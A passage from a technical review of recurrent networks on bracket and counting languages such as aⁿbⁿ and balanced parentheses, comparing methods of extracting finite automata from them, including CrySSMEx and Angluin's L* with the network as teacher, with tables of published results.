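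### Longer strings and deeper strings

Long balanced strings are usually also deep. In the ReLU experiments, the maximum depth of a string averaged 8.5 in the training set and 56.1 in the 1,000-symbol test set. A network that fails on the test strings could therefore be failing because of their length, their depth or both.

The semi-Dyck-1 results help to separate the effect of length from that of high counts. El-Naggar and colleagues made semi-Dyck-1 strings by randomly turning half the opening brackets of balanced strings into closing ones, which kept the strings long but the counts low. In their 1,000-symbol strings, the highest count averaged only 7.4. Five ReLU units trained on short strings of this kind got all the long ones right, but averaged 3.2% on balanced strings of 1,000 symbols. So length alone did not make them fail, though the extra closing brackets may also have helped by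 repeatedly returning the count to zero and erasing any accumulated error.

In *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (2020), Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues drew the same distinction for languages with several kinds of brackets. Recurrent networks did almost perfectly on test strings within the training range of lengths, but poorly on longer ones. When nesting depth had a fixed limit, however, they generalised to much longer strings.

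With k kinds of brackets and at most m open at once, a network has to store which brackets are open and in what order. There are 1 + k + k² + ... + kᵐ possibilities. For one kind of bracket, this is m + 1, one for each depth from 0 to m. For 30 kinds and a depth of 5, it is 25,137,931, which requires 25 bits. In *RNNs Can Generate Bounded Hierarchical Languages with Optimal Memory* (2020), John Hewitt and colleagues proved that a recurrent network can do this with a number of hidden units proportional to m log k, and that no design can use fundamentally fewer. They limited the depth because nesting in human languages is shallow. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025), which uses the same family of languages, gives 3 as a sufficient depth for clauses in typical European languages.

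A language with limited depth is regular, so the LSTM has no advantage on it under the finite-precision argument. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) compares networks on balanced strings of one bracket type with six depth limits. The networks were trained on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. Gated DeltaNet is a recent recurrent design whose updates are linear in its memory, which makes it easier to train in parallel.

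| Depth limit | SRN | LSTM | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 97.7% | 91.6% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 97.1% | 98.4% | 75.6% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 89.0% | 76.0% |
| 12 | 92.7% | 82.1% | 74.6% |

The LSTM, which can represent an unlimited counter, did worse than the SRN at the two highest limits, possibly because such a counter is the wrong solution here. With a limit of 12, the network has to reject a¹³b¹³, which an unlimited counter would accept. The averages come from only three training runs, and some results varied widely between runs, so the ranking of the networks is uncertain. Pert and colleagues' own model scored 96.0% at a limit of 12, and they attribute its remaining errors to gaps in the coverage of the short training strings.

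*State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) also found that an SRN outperformed newer designs, here on a balanced-parentheses task with training strings of 16 symbols. At 64 symbols, the SRN's accuracy averaged 98.8% over five runs. Two versions of the paper's own state-space model, a recurrent network with a mainly linear update, averaged 84.5% and 87.1%. Three runs of Mamba, a widely used state-space model, scored between 86.8% and 96.0%. These strings are much shorter than the 1,000-symbol strings on which El-Naggar and colleagues' LSTMs failed, and the SRN's average had already fallen below 100% by 48 symbols.

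### Several kinds of brackets

A cell can still act as a counter if its value drifts. Suzgun and colleagues plotted the cell values of an LSTM trained on a language with six kinds of brackets. Each kind must balance, but different kinds may cross. Six of the LSTM's eight cells closely followed the depths of the six kinds. When brackets must also nest properly, separate counts are not enough, and there is more reason to doubt that the network has learned the rule.

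Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, asked whether LSTMs learn rules or statistical regularities. They trained LSTMs to complete strings with two kinds of brackets, and examined the networks' internal states, memory requirements and generalisation. The LSTMs scored well overall, but Sennhauser and Berwick concluded that the networks had learned an efficient approximation rather than the underlying context-free rules.

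Results from Suzgun and colleagues support Sennhauser and Berwick's reading for two kinds of brackets. One of their LSTMs learned to predict the last closing bracket of a string with two kinds of brackets perfectly, but its cells appeared to be counting in a complicated way. When LSTMs had to predict the full set of permitted symbols at every step, the best got only 48% of strings right within the training lengths, and the median on longer strings was 0.2%. The reading doesn't apply to one kind of bracket, where a network only has to store the depth and its cells visibly track it.

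*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer recurrent design on 30 kinds of brackets with a maximum depth of 5. The model must name the bracket that would close the most recent open one, or report that none is open. It updates its hidden state five times for each symbol, using the same weights each time, and never resets it. After training on strings of at most 40 symbols, it kept an accuracy of about 80% per symbol on strings of up to 100,000. Its hidden states also formed clusters that corresponded to features such as depth.

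That accuracy is far above chance with 30 kinds of brackets, so the model had retained much of the structure at 2,500 times its training length. But Suzgun and colleagues counted a string as correct only if every prediction was right. If each prediction independently had an 80% chance of being right, the model would get a 40-symbol string correct about once in 7,500 attempts.

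## Extraction by dividing the state space

A researcher who divides a network's hidden-state space into regions has to decide where to put the boundaries, which strings to run through the network, and when to treat two regions as the same state. For a network trained on aⁿbⁿ, these decisions can determine whether the extracted machine accepts aababb.

### Regular grids

The simplest division is a grid, such as the one Omlin and Giles used. Splitting the range of each of N hidden units into q intervals gives qᴺ cells. Their networks had eight hidden units, so even q = 3 gives 6,561 cells.

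Their extractor visits only the cells that the network can reach. It starts from the network's initial hidden state, whose cell becomes the machine's start state. It then feeds the network each possible symbol and adds a transition to the cell that the new hidden state falls into. If that cell is new, it becomes a new state, and the extractor later tries every symbol from there too. The search ends when no new cells turn up. States in which the network's output is above 0.5 become accepting states, and the extractor then minimises the machine.

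Many hidden states can fall into the same cell, but the extractor continues only from the first one it reaches. If another state in the cell would later lead to a different cell, the extracted machine omits this, which is the danger Kolen described. The order in which the extractor tries the symbols can also change the result, though Omlin and Giles found that minimising the machine usually removes these differences.

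Because the search tries every symbol from every cell, it also runs the network on sequences that no training string contains. In an aⁿbⁿ network, it would feed in an a after aab, unless aab led to a cell it had already explored. Whether the machine accepts aababb would then depend at least partly on what the network does. The machine is larger, though, and Jacobsson found that searches of this kind produce many states that the network never visits while processing aⁿbⁿ strings. The alternative is to run the network on a chosen sample of strings and record only what happens on those.

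Grids work particularly badly for counters. When Jacobsson applied one to his aⁿbⁿ networks, he typically needed at least 40 × 40 cells before the extracted machine behaved like the network, and the machine then had between 25 and 70 states. A rough calculation shows why the grid has to be so fine. In the network that Wiles and colleagues plotted, each a multiplied the distance from a fixed point by about −0.775. After eight a's the distance is 13% of its starting value, and after ten it is 8%, on the same side of the point. If the starting distance is half the width of the square, these two hidden states are only 0.026 apart, and a grid needs about 40 intervals per side to be sure of separating them. Most of the resulting 1,600 cells are in regions that don't need this precision.

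### Machines that keep growing

Blair and Pollack used fine divisions for a different purpose, to find out whether a network implements a finite automaton. They started with two regions, the hidden states in which the network accepts and those in which it rejects. If a symbol took points in one region to different regions, they split that region according to where its points went, then checked all the regions again.

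If the splitting eventually stops, each symbol takes all the points of a region into the same next region, so the current region determines the network's answer to any continuation. Blair and Pollack prove that the resulting finite machine gives the same answers as the network on strings of every length. If the network's language is not regular, no finite machine can match it on all strings, so the splitting never stops.

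On a computer, the procedure always stops, because a program can represent only finitely many points in the space. Blair and Pollack therefore ran it at two resolutions and compared the sizes of the resulting machines. The table gives the results for their seven sets of training strings, and its last column shows the effect of longer training.

| Training set | States at 200 × 200 | States at 500 × 500 | Smallest automaton for the strings | With further training |
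|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 | still not regular |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 | still not regular |
| 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 | 4 states at both resolutions |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 | |
| 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 | 3 states at both resolutions |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 | still not regular |

The network is probably implementing a finite automaton if the extracted automaton stays the same size as the state space is divided more finely, and probably isn't if the extracted automaton grows sharply. By this test, five of the seven networks had learned a non-regular language when they first mastered their training strings, although a finite automaton with at most five states would have fitted the same strings. Three of those five were still non-regular after 10,000 passes through the training set.

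After 371 passes, the procedure at the finer resolution produced machines with up to 2,564 states from the network for set 4. One pass later, the weights had moved by only 0.004, but the procedure ended with four states. For set 5, the machine shrank as the resolution increased. Blair and Pollack conclude that this network is regular but that only a fine grid reveals it. Its hidden states formed no visible clusters, so a network can behave like a finite automaton without looking like one when plotted.

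The test can mislead, because a finite automaton with thousands of states could appear to grow between two resolutions. Counting networks pose the opposite problem, because their growth may be slow. Going from 200 to 500 intervals makes each cell 2.5 times narrower. If each a multiplies distances by 0.70, as in the linear example of a counting SRN, two or three a's make them 2.5 times smaller, so the finer grid would distinguish only two or three more depths. Several resolutions would be needed to tell such slow, steady growth from a rounding effect.

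### How CrySSMEx splits and merges

Jacobsson's extractor, CrySSMEx (for Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor), divides the state space only where the network's behaviour requires it. It works from a record of the network running on sample strings. Each entry contains a hidden state, the symbol the network read in that state, the output it gave, and the next hidden state.

1. Put every hidden state into one region, which gives a machine with a single state.
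2. In each region, look for a symbol that leads to more than one output. If there is none, look for a symbol that leads to more than one next region. If several symbols qualify, choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
3. Group the hidden states that received this symbol by the output or next region that followed. Take the average of each group, and split the region so that every point belongs to the nearest average. Repeat this until the groups are fully separated.
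4. Rebuild the machine, and merge states that the record gives no reason to keep apart.
5. Stop if every transition in the record now has one output and one next state. Otherwise return to step 2.

For aⁿbⁿ, one can work out the first few rounds by hand. One string for each n from 1 to 10 gives 55 a's and 55 b's. The network in Jacobsson's figure predicts an a after every a. After a b, it predicts an a if the string is complete and a b otherwise. The string is complete after 10 of the 55 b's (18%). Only the output after b is uncertain, so the first split separates the hidden states at depth 1, where the next b completes the string, from those at greater depths.

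The machine now has two states, one for depth 1 and one for all other depths. Its outputs are certain, but the transitions from the larger region are not: 10 of 46 a's (22%) and 9 of 45 b's (20%) lead to depth 1. The entropy is higher for a (0.76 bits) than for b (0.72 bits), so the extractor splits the region by where a leads. An a leads to depth 1 only from depth 0, so the split separates depth 0 from the other depths at which a's arrive. Later rounds can recognise depth 2 because a b leads from it to depth 1, then depth 3 because a b leads from it to depth 2, and so on. The percentages match those printed on the first two machines in Jacobsson's figure.

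The user does not have to choose the number of regions, and the same record always gives the same machine. The regions can have any shape, and nearby states can fall in different regions, because the method groups states by how the network continues from them.

Merging is less straightforward. In ordinary automata theory, if state A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C, but this fails when the record has gaps. In the aⁿbⁿ record, only a's follow depth 0 and only b's follow aab, so no recorded input distinguishes them. Nor does any input distinguish aab from a single a, since a b completes the string in both cases. But depth 0 and a single a differ, because after reading ab the network predicts a new string if it started from depth 0 and another b if it started from a single a.

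Jacobsson therefore merges two states only if the record does not distinguish them and both are indistinguishable from exactly the same other states. He describes this as one restrictive choice among several. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, use a looser rule that merges all three states in such a chain, even though two of them differ. This rule worked in their experiments, but they warn that a single state with no outgoing transitions would make every state merge into one.

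### The closed-world assumption

CrySSMEx and Blair and Pollack's procedure both stop when the machine is deterministic. In Blair and Pollack's procedure, this guarantees that the machine is correct for all strings, because the procedure considers every hidden state that the network can reach. CrySSMEx considers only the hidden states in the record, so it guarantees only that the machine reproduces the record. Jacobsson calls this the closed-world assumption, meaning that the extractor treats the sampled strings as the whole world and guarantees nothing about any others.

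He sees the missing transitions as an advantage, because they show what the user does not yet know about the network. He suggests searching the machine for such gaps and generating strings to fill them. If the record covers aⁿbⁿ up to n = 10, the machine has no transition for an eleventh a, which would lead to testing a¹¹b¹¹. But merging states can hide gaps. If the extractor has merged the states after a and aab, the search would miss aababb, although nobody has tested the network on it.

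Jacobsson and colleagues analysed a network with 1,000 recurrent units using 200 English-like sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman", each with exactly one relative clause. The second machine in the series had five states, and a loop among them allowed endless chains of relative clauses, such as "boy that sees girls that like boys that ...". This generalises the grammar correctly, but the record contained no evidence for it. The machine also sometimes predicted the end of the sentence after "woman" when the main verb was still missing, a mistake the network never made.

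### One hundred networks and eleven states

Jacobsson trained his 100 aⁿbⁿ SRNs with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best sets of weights. He recorded each network on 200 strings of each length, which came to 22,000 symbols. On these strings, every eleven-state machine gave the same outputs as its network.

The machines nevertheless fell into two types, with 90 networks producing one type and ten the other. The error at each round followed one of two curves exactly, depending on the type, and extraction took either nine or ten rounds. Jacobsson suspected that the networks count in different ways but left the reason open.

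The method did worse with smaller samples. With only ten strings of each length, splitting and merging could undo each other, so that the extractor returned to an earlier machine and looped. By default, the program now stops when this happens. It can also skip the merge, but the deterministic machine it then finds has more than eleven states.

Longer strings caused problems for extraction only with some networks. If a network generalised perfectly beyond n = 10, extraction worked as before and could also capture a simple error, such as ending too early at n = 11. But when errors depended on the preceding symbols in a complicated way, the extracted machine kept growing with every round, limited only by the size of the record. Jacobsson thought such networks might be chaotic.

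Frank and Jacobsson (2010), in *Sentence-processing in echo state networks*, found a similar link between how well a network generalises and the size of the machine extracted from it. An echo state network is a recurrent network whose recurrent weights are not trained. One that generalised well to new sentences gave a concise machine, while one that generalised badly gave a massive machine, with its state space broken into many fragments.

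### Why eleven states?

If the extractor merged all hidden states at the same depth, whether the network reached them by reading a or b, it would produce one state for each depth from 0 to 10. The percentages on the second machine show that it did so at depth 1. The 22% of a's that lead into the smaller region are the first a's of strings, and the 20% of b's that do so lower the depth from 2 to 1. The hidden states after a and aab therefore lie in the same region, and later rounds need not separate them.

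For the other depths, we can count states. The machine needs ten different states for a, aa, and so on up to a¹⁰, because each requires a different number of b's before the network predicts a new string. This leaves one state for depth 0 and for any depth whose state when reached by a b has not merged with its state when reached by an a. Depths 1 to 9 each require a different number of b's, so at most one of them can use the leftover state. The two states have therefore merged for at least eight of these nine depths.

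The ninth may be an exception. In a machine with exactly one state for each depth, only an a can follow depth 0 and only a b can follow depth 10. No input in the record distinguishes these two states, so the merging rule, as Jacobsson published it, would combine them and leave ten states. The same rule gives eleven states if depth 0 instead shares its state with one depth reached by reading a b, such as depth 2. These two never conflict, because only a's follow depth 0 and only b's follow a depth reached by a b.

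This is deduced from the published algorithm, and Jacobsson does not describe his machines this way. It could also explain why there were two types. Depth 0 is grouped with whichever depth reached by a b lies in the same region when the splitting finishes, and that depth could differ between networks.

The exception matters for strings in which an a follows a b. The machine in Jacobsson's figure should process aababb correctly, because aab puts it in the same state as a. But suppose depth 0 shares a state with the b-reached depth 2. After aaab the machine would be in this shared state, and the only recorded a-transition from there is the one that begins a new string. On aaababbb, the next a would therefore take the machine to depth 1 instead of depth 3, and it would predict the end after one b instead of three. If another network had the exception at depth 1, its machine would make the same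 kind of mistake on aababb.

So a machine with eleven states may accept some balanced strings outside aⁿbⁿ and misjudge others. Both results come from how the extractor grouped the hidden states, because the network never processed an a after a b while brackets were open.

### Replacing levels with a counter

Jacobsson regarded any finite machine for aⁿbⁿ as an illusory abstraction, and proposed replacing repeated groups of states with a level variable, L. CrySSMEx stores its regions in a tree, where a region's level is roughly the number of splits needed to isolate it. He conjectured that these levels might correspond to the height of a stack. This is plausible for aⁿbⁿ because the extractor can recognise each depth only after it has isolated the one below.

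Applied to a machine that has one state for each depth, the replacement gives a very short rule:

on a: L := L + 1, and predict a
on b: L := L − 1, and predict a if L is now 0, otherwise b

Jacobsson's diagram shows only the middle of such a series. He notes that a complete rule also needs an initial value for L and special treatment at the smallest and largest levels. These details determine which language the rule describes. If L may not exceed 10, the rule describes balanced strings of depth at most 10, and without this limit it describes balanced strings of any depth. If L may also fall below zero, the rule accepts every string with equally many a's and b's, including abba. The record up to n = 10 fits all three versions.

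None of the three is aⁿbⁿ, because a machine that merges states reached by a with states reached by b does not record whether a b has occurred. Getting aⁿbⁿ would require applying the replacement to a machine with separate series for the a's and the b's. The rule would then contain both L and a record of the current series. The extractor's merging step therefore affects the choice between aⁿbⁿ and balanced parentheses before anyone introduces a counter.

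Jacobsson did not test the proposal, which would relax the closed-world assumption and turn a finite record into a hypothesis about all n. Yellin and Weiss later developed a related idea into a working algorithm, but they look for the repetition in a series of automata rather than in the levels of a single machine.

### Machines for differences and mistakes

The same extractor can describe how two networks differ. Jacobsson suggests feeding both networks the same symbols and treating their hidden states as one longer vector. If the extractor records only whether their outputs agree, the extracted machine describes when they disagree. He proposes measuring the distance between the networks by the logarithm of the machine's number of states, which is zero if their outputs always agree.

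The distance between two networks also depends on the sample of strings. Two networks that are both perfect on aⁿbⁿ up to n = 10 would have a distance of zero on those strings, even if one accepts aababb and the other rejects it. The sample would have to include strings with an a after a b to reveal the difference.

Jacobsson's "grammar of mistakes" replaces one of the networks with the correct answers. For aⁿbⁿ, one could run the network alongside a program that keeps an exact count, so that the combined state also determines the correct prediction. The resulting machine may not be simple. If a network's only error comes after a¹²b¹¹, a machine that signals only this error must still count twelve a's and eleven b's.

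### Networks that merge their own states

In Jacobsson's study, the extractor decides after training which hidden states to treat as one. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) examines a network in which hidden states merge during training. The network's task was streaming parity, which means reporting after each symbol whether the number of 1's so far is even or odd. Two states are enough, since each 1 switches between them and each 0 leaves the state unchanged.

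They trained a network with 100 recurrent ReLU units on all sequences of up to ten symbols, and it gave correct answers on sequences of up to 10,000.

To see how this happened, they extracted an automaton after every pass through the data. Their method treats the hidden vector after each sequence as a state, so it needs no grid. Two sequences share a state only if they lead to the same vector. At first the automaton had few states and random outputs. It grew into a full tree with a separate state for each training sequence, in effect a lookup table. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and soon every transition led to an existing state. At that point the network began to generalise to all the lengths tested.

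Training rewarded only correct answers on short sequences, so it is not obvious why states should merge. Van Rossem and Saxe's explanation relies on continuity. Suppose two sequences have nearby hidden states and should produce the same output, but only one of them does. Moving the wrong one towards the right one corrects its output, and this can be the fastest way to reduce the error. In their simplified model, two hidden states merge if the correct outputs agree after every shared continuation in the training data and

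C < N × Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

Here N is the number of shared continuations, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter original sequence. G, which is below 1, measures how much each step shrinks distances at the start of training, and C is an unknown constant. Merging is therefore more likely with more data, smaller initial weights and longer sequences. In the parity experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every continuation. Some states for short sequences stayed separate, which made the automaton larger than necessary but did not affect its answers.

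The model describes only pairs of nearby states and leaves out the rest of training. It also assumes that the network can behave like any smooth function. The conclusion about length depends less on these assumptions. Once every transition leads back to an existing state, a longer sequence cannot take the network to a new one. If the training data also cover every state of the correct automaton, the finite rule holds at every length. In Jacobsson's machines, not every transition leads back to an existing state, since an eleventh a leads outside the recorded states.

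Van Rossem and Saxe did not study aⁿbⁿ or balanced parentheses, but their condition suggests which hidden states could merge in a network that learned to accept or reject all strings of up to ten symbols. For balanced parentheses, with a opening and b closing, the states after a and aab could merge, because any continuation should get the same answer after either string. For aⁿbⁿ they could not, because adding abb to a gives aabb, which is in the language, while adding it to aab gives aababb, which is not. A network trained only on strings in aⁿbⁿ is never given the correct answer for aababb, so the condition does not show whether its states could merge.

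Merging could not produce a complete rule for either language, because every additional a needs a new state. It could even introduce a depth limit. If training strings have at most ten symbols, none that begins with a⁶ has room for six matching b's. All of these strings are therefore labelled "reject", as are all strings that begin with b. Since the training data don't distinguish a⁶ from b, their hidden states could merge, and the network would then reject a⁶b⁶. Parity avoids this problem because its two states require different outputs immediately, even after the longest training sequence.

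## Extraction by asking the network questions

CrySSMEx works from a fixed record of strings and gives no guarantee about any others. Another approach is to choose strings during extraction. The extractor proposes an automaton, searches for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree, and uses that string to improve the automaton.

### Angluin's L* algorithm

Dana Angluin published an algorithm of this kind, L*, in 1987. It learns a regular language from a teacher, which can be any system that answers two types of question. A membership question is whether a particular string belongs to the language. An equivalence question is whether a proposed automaton is right. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string the automaton misclassifies.

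L* keeps the answers in a table. Each row stands for a string read so far, and each column for an ending that might follow it. L* treats two strings with identical rows as the same state until a new ending gives them different answers. The rounds below apply the version of L* in Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018) to balanced parentheses, with a as the opening bracket and the empty string counted as balanced.

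The table starts with only the empty ending, so it records just whether each string is balanced. The empty string is balanced and a is not, so the automaton needs two states. The strings b and aa are also unbalanced, so they share a state with a, while ab shares one with the empty string. The resulting automaton accepts ab, but it also accepts bb, because it treats an initial b like an initial a.

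The teacher returns bb as a counterexample. The ending b separates the two strings that the automaton confused, since ab is balanced and bb is not. With this ending as a second column, b gets a state of its own, which is the trap, and aa falls into the trap too. The new automaton accepts the empty string, ab, abab and so on, which are the balanced strings of depth at most 1. Its counterexample is aabb, which adds the ending bb and gives this table:

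| String so far | Nothing added | b added | bb added | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject | reject | depth 0 |
| a | reject | accept | reject | depth 1 |
| aa | reject | reject | accept | depth 2 |
| b | reject | reject | reject | trap |
| ab | accept | reject | reject | depth 0 |
| aab | reject | accept | reject | depth 1 |
| aaa | reject | reject | reject | trap |

The automaton now accepts every balanced string of depth at most 2. Each further counterexample can add another level of depth, but the process never ends because no finite automaton recognises the whole language.

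Every entry in the table would be the same if the target were aⁿbⁿ with n = 0 allowed, so L* would propose the same automaton given the same counterexamples. That automaton accepts abab and aababb. L* extends only one string for each state, so it has not yet queried any string that continues ab or aab with an a. A counterexample such as abab would correct the automaton, because the suffix ab distinguishes the empty string from ab. L* can therefore distinguish aⁿbⁿ from balanced parentheses only if the teacher finds such a string.

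### The network as teacher

If a network is trained to accept or reject strings, running it on a string answers a membership question. Equivalence questions are harder, because nobody can compare an automaton with a network on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by comparing the proposed automaton with a second one, which they build by dividing the hidden states into regions and using Omlin and Giles's search. They start with a single region and split it only when necessary.

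The check runs both automata and the network in parallel. If the network and the proposed automaton classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample. A conflict also arises when one region corresponds to two states of the proposed automaton. Suppose the automaton accepts balanced strings of depth at most 1, and the hidden states after a and aa lie in the same region. The ending b separates the automaton's two states, since it accepts ab and rejects aab. The network also accepts ab and rejects aab, so the region is too coarse. The extractor splits it in two with a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between groups of points.

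Suppose the region instead contains the hidden states after a and aab. The automaton accepts ab and rejects aabb, but the network accepts both. Here the automaton is wrong, and L* receives aabb as a counterexample.

Every counterexample found in this way is genuine, because the network has processed it. But the check can miss some, because it explores each region only from the first hidden state it finds there. Suppose a network has learned aⁿbⁿ, and L* proposes the automaton for balanced strings of depth at most 2. The strings a and aab lead to the same state of this automaton. If their hidden states also lie in the same region, there is no conflict, so the search does not continue from aab. The check can then accept the automaton without trying the counterexample aababb. Weiss and colleagues state that agreement between the two automata does not guarantee agreement with the network.

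To avoid stopping too early, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav make the first split much finer than the later ones. It divides the space along up to ten of the dimensions in which the conflicting hidden states differ most, giving up to 1,024 regions. They also supply one accepted and one rejected string as possible counterexamples. In a longer journal version, *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* (2022), they tested the method without the fine first split and the random strings used as extra checks. For networks trained on five-state automata with three symbols, agreement between the extracted automaton and the network fell from about 100% to about 65%, because the check usually accepted the first proposed automaton.

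Splitting on demand makes it possible to study much larger networks. A fixed grid with only two intervals per hidden unit has 2⁵⁰ regions for 50 units. For LSTMs with 500 hidden units per layer, trained on ten-state automata, the journal version's method recovered ten states in an average of 16 seconds and agreed with the networks on practically all test strings. A fixed grid had produced an average of 64,720 states when it reached its 500-second limit, and its automata had no complete path for any test string of length 50.

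In 2018, Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine proposed a simpler equivalence check that draws random strings and looks for one on which the automaton and the network disagree. It needs no access to the hidden states and comes with a statistical guarantee. If 1,000 random strings reveal no disagreement, one can be 95% confident that the two disagree on less than about 0.3% of strings drawn the same way. The guarantee is weak for a language whose members are rare among random strings, because an automaton that rejects everything could meet it.

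### Balanced parentheses, one depth at a time

Weiss and colleagues compared the two checks on balanced parentheses. Their 28-symbol alphabet consists of the two brackets and the letters a to z. The letters may appear anywhere and do not affect the balance. They trained a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of 50 hidden units, on about 44,700 labelled strings with brackets nested up to depth 11. Both networks correctly classified every training string and at least 99.9% of a separate set of random strings. They allowed 400 seconds for each extraction.

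The table gives the successive counterexamples and the time the check took to find each one.

| Counterexample | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| )) | 1.1 s | 1.4 s |
| (()) | 1.2 s | 1.6 s |
| ((())) | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| four nested pairs | 3.1 s | 3.1 s |
| five nested pairs | 3.8 s | 3.4 s |
| six nested pairs | 4.4 s | 4.7 s |
| seven nested pairs | 6.6 s | 6.3 s |
| eight nested pairs | 9.2 s | 9.2 s |
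| nine nested pairs | | 14.0 s |
| an unbalanced string containing v | 10.7 s | |
| a nested string containing a and z | 8.3 s | |

The sequence begins as in the example worked by hand. After )) ruled out the first automaton, each counterexample raised the depth by one, and both extractions reached an automaton for depth 8. Random sampling reached only depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM. Its last counterexample for the LSTM had 24 symbols and took 231.5 seconds to find. Balanced strings are rare in random samples from this alphabet. For example, a random string of length 4 has a one in 614,656 chance of being (()).

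Unlike the earlier counterexamples, the GRU's ninth was an unbalanced string that the network accepts. The automaton that L* built next no longer described balanced parentheses up to any depth. Finite precision prevents a GRU from counting without limit, so some error was expected, but this one appeared just after the automaton for depth 8, even though the training strings reached depth 11. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the network had fitted peculiarities of the training data, which neither its perfect training score nor random sampling had revealed.

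The LSTM's extraction, by contrast, ended because time ran out while L* was revising the automaton after the counterexample with nine nested pairs. Finding all nine counterexamples took only about 47 of the 400 seconds, so the limit of depth 8 reflects the time L* takes to run, not a known limit of the network. Both final automata agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training strings, but that figure mainly reflects agreement at the depths common in the training set.

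### Large automata as a warning

L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits all the answers so far. In Weiss and colleagues' method, these answers come from running the network, so any complexity in the automaton reflects complexity in the network's behaviour. A fixed grid, by contrast, can add states just because of where its boundaries lie.

This makes the size of the extracted automaton informative when the target is a small regular language. In the journal version, Weiss and colleagues trained networks on random ten-state automata with three symbols. Each row of the table averages ten networks, and fidelity is how often the extracted automaton and the network agree on strings of length 1,000.

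| Network | Units per layer | Network's test accuracy | States extracted | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50 | 91% | 67.8 | 88% |
| LSTM | 100 | 99% | 23.4 | 99% |
| LSTM | 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% |
| GRU | 50 | 94% | 76.2 | 92% |
| GRU | 100 | 100% | 23.3 | 100% |
| GRU | 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% |

The networks that had learned the language gave automata of the right size, and the less accurate ones gave much larger automata. The GRUs in the fifth row scored 100% after rounding, but their automata had more than twice as many states as the target on average, which suggests that at least some of these networks made errors the tests rarely caught.

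More extraction time did not help much with badly trained networks. Small LSTMs reached only 74% accuracy on targets with ten states and ten symbols. The automata extracted from them grew from an average of 116 states after 50 seconds to 810 after 1,000 seconds, while fidelity on long strings rose only from 85% to 90%. Weiss and colleagues found that L* spent most of this time revising its large tables.

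An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training and 2,000 test strings, but extraction showed within seconds that it accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. After 178 seconds L* produced an automaton with 134 states, whose agreement with the network on the training set was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what this network had learned.

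When a network has learned balanced parentheses, the extracted automaton keeps growing by one state for each nesting depth, so the warning sign is irregular growth rather than size alone. Weiss and colleagues saw irregular growth in a GRU trained on three kinds of brackets with neutral letters. The automata grew regularly up to the 24th, which had 26 states, but the next one had 47. This larger automaton showed that the network accepted a string whose brackets closed in the wrong order. The error seemed to begin at a neutral letter, which should have had no effect.

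### A comparison with quantisation

In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) compared L* with quantisation on a much larger scale. According to the abstract, they trained 3,600 networks of four types, including LSTMs, GRUs and a second-order network, with ten random initialisations for each setting. The languages were the seven Tomita grammars, small regular languages often used for such tests, and four bracket languages with 2, 3, 6 and 8 kinds of brackets. The study did not include aⁿbⁿ or balanced parentheses with one kind of bracket.

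L* and quantisation extracted similarly accurate automata from fully trained networks on the Tomita grammars, but L* sometimes produced far too many states. For one language with a four-state automaton, it produced more than 200 states for some networks, while quantisation usually produced fewer than ten. On the bracket languages, quantisation was more accurate and more stable. For two of the network types, the standard deviation of accuracy across initialisations was 16% to 22% with L* and 5% to 15% with quantisation. For the second-order network, the standard deviation was between 0.5% and 3% with both methods.

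Dave and colleagues conclude that quantisation is the better method, especially for imperfectly trained networks, but this depends on what the rules are for. They measure the automata's accuracy on labelled test strings, not their fidelity to the network. When they stopped training early, at about 85% accuracy, a faithful automaton should have reproduced the networks' many errors, and it may have needed to be large to do so. A small, correct automaton would hide those errors, as Omlin and Giles's automata did.

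The poor results on brackets are harder to explain in this way, because the LSTMs and GRUs reached nearly 100% accuracy, yet many of the automata that L* extracted from them scored below 50%. These automata must have disagreed with the networks on about half the strings or more, so their fidelity was poor too. Dave and colleagues observe that L* depended heavily on the initial counterexamples, which was a particular problem for brackets. The comparison also favoured quantisation somewhat, because they used it to extract five automata per network and kept the one that did best on a validation set.

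### Asking a network that only predicts

L* needs yes-or-no answers, but a network trained on the prediction task outputs probabilities for the next symbol. Weiss and colleagues convert these with a threshold t. They count a string as accepted if the network assigns a probability of at least t to each symbol, given the symbols before it, and to the end of the string after the last symbol. A single symbol with a probability below t is therefore enough for the string to be rejected.

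They tried this on an LSTM trained only on aⁿbⁿ strings, with t = 0.1. Within the 400-second limit, L* produced a series of automata that reached n = 20. The check found each counterexample in under five seconds, but L* took 46, 54 and 63 seconds to build the last three automata. The training strings had an average length of 50 (n = 25), so the extraction stayed within lengths the network had trained on.

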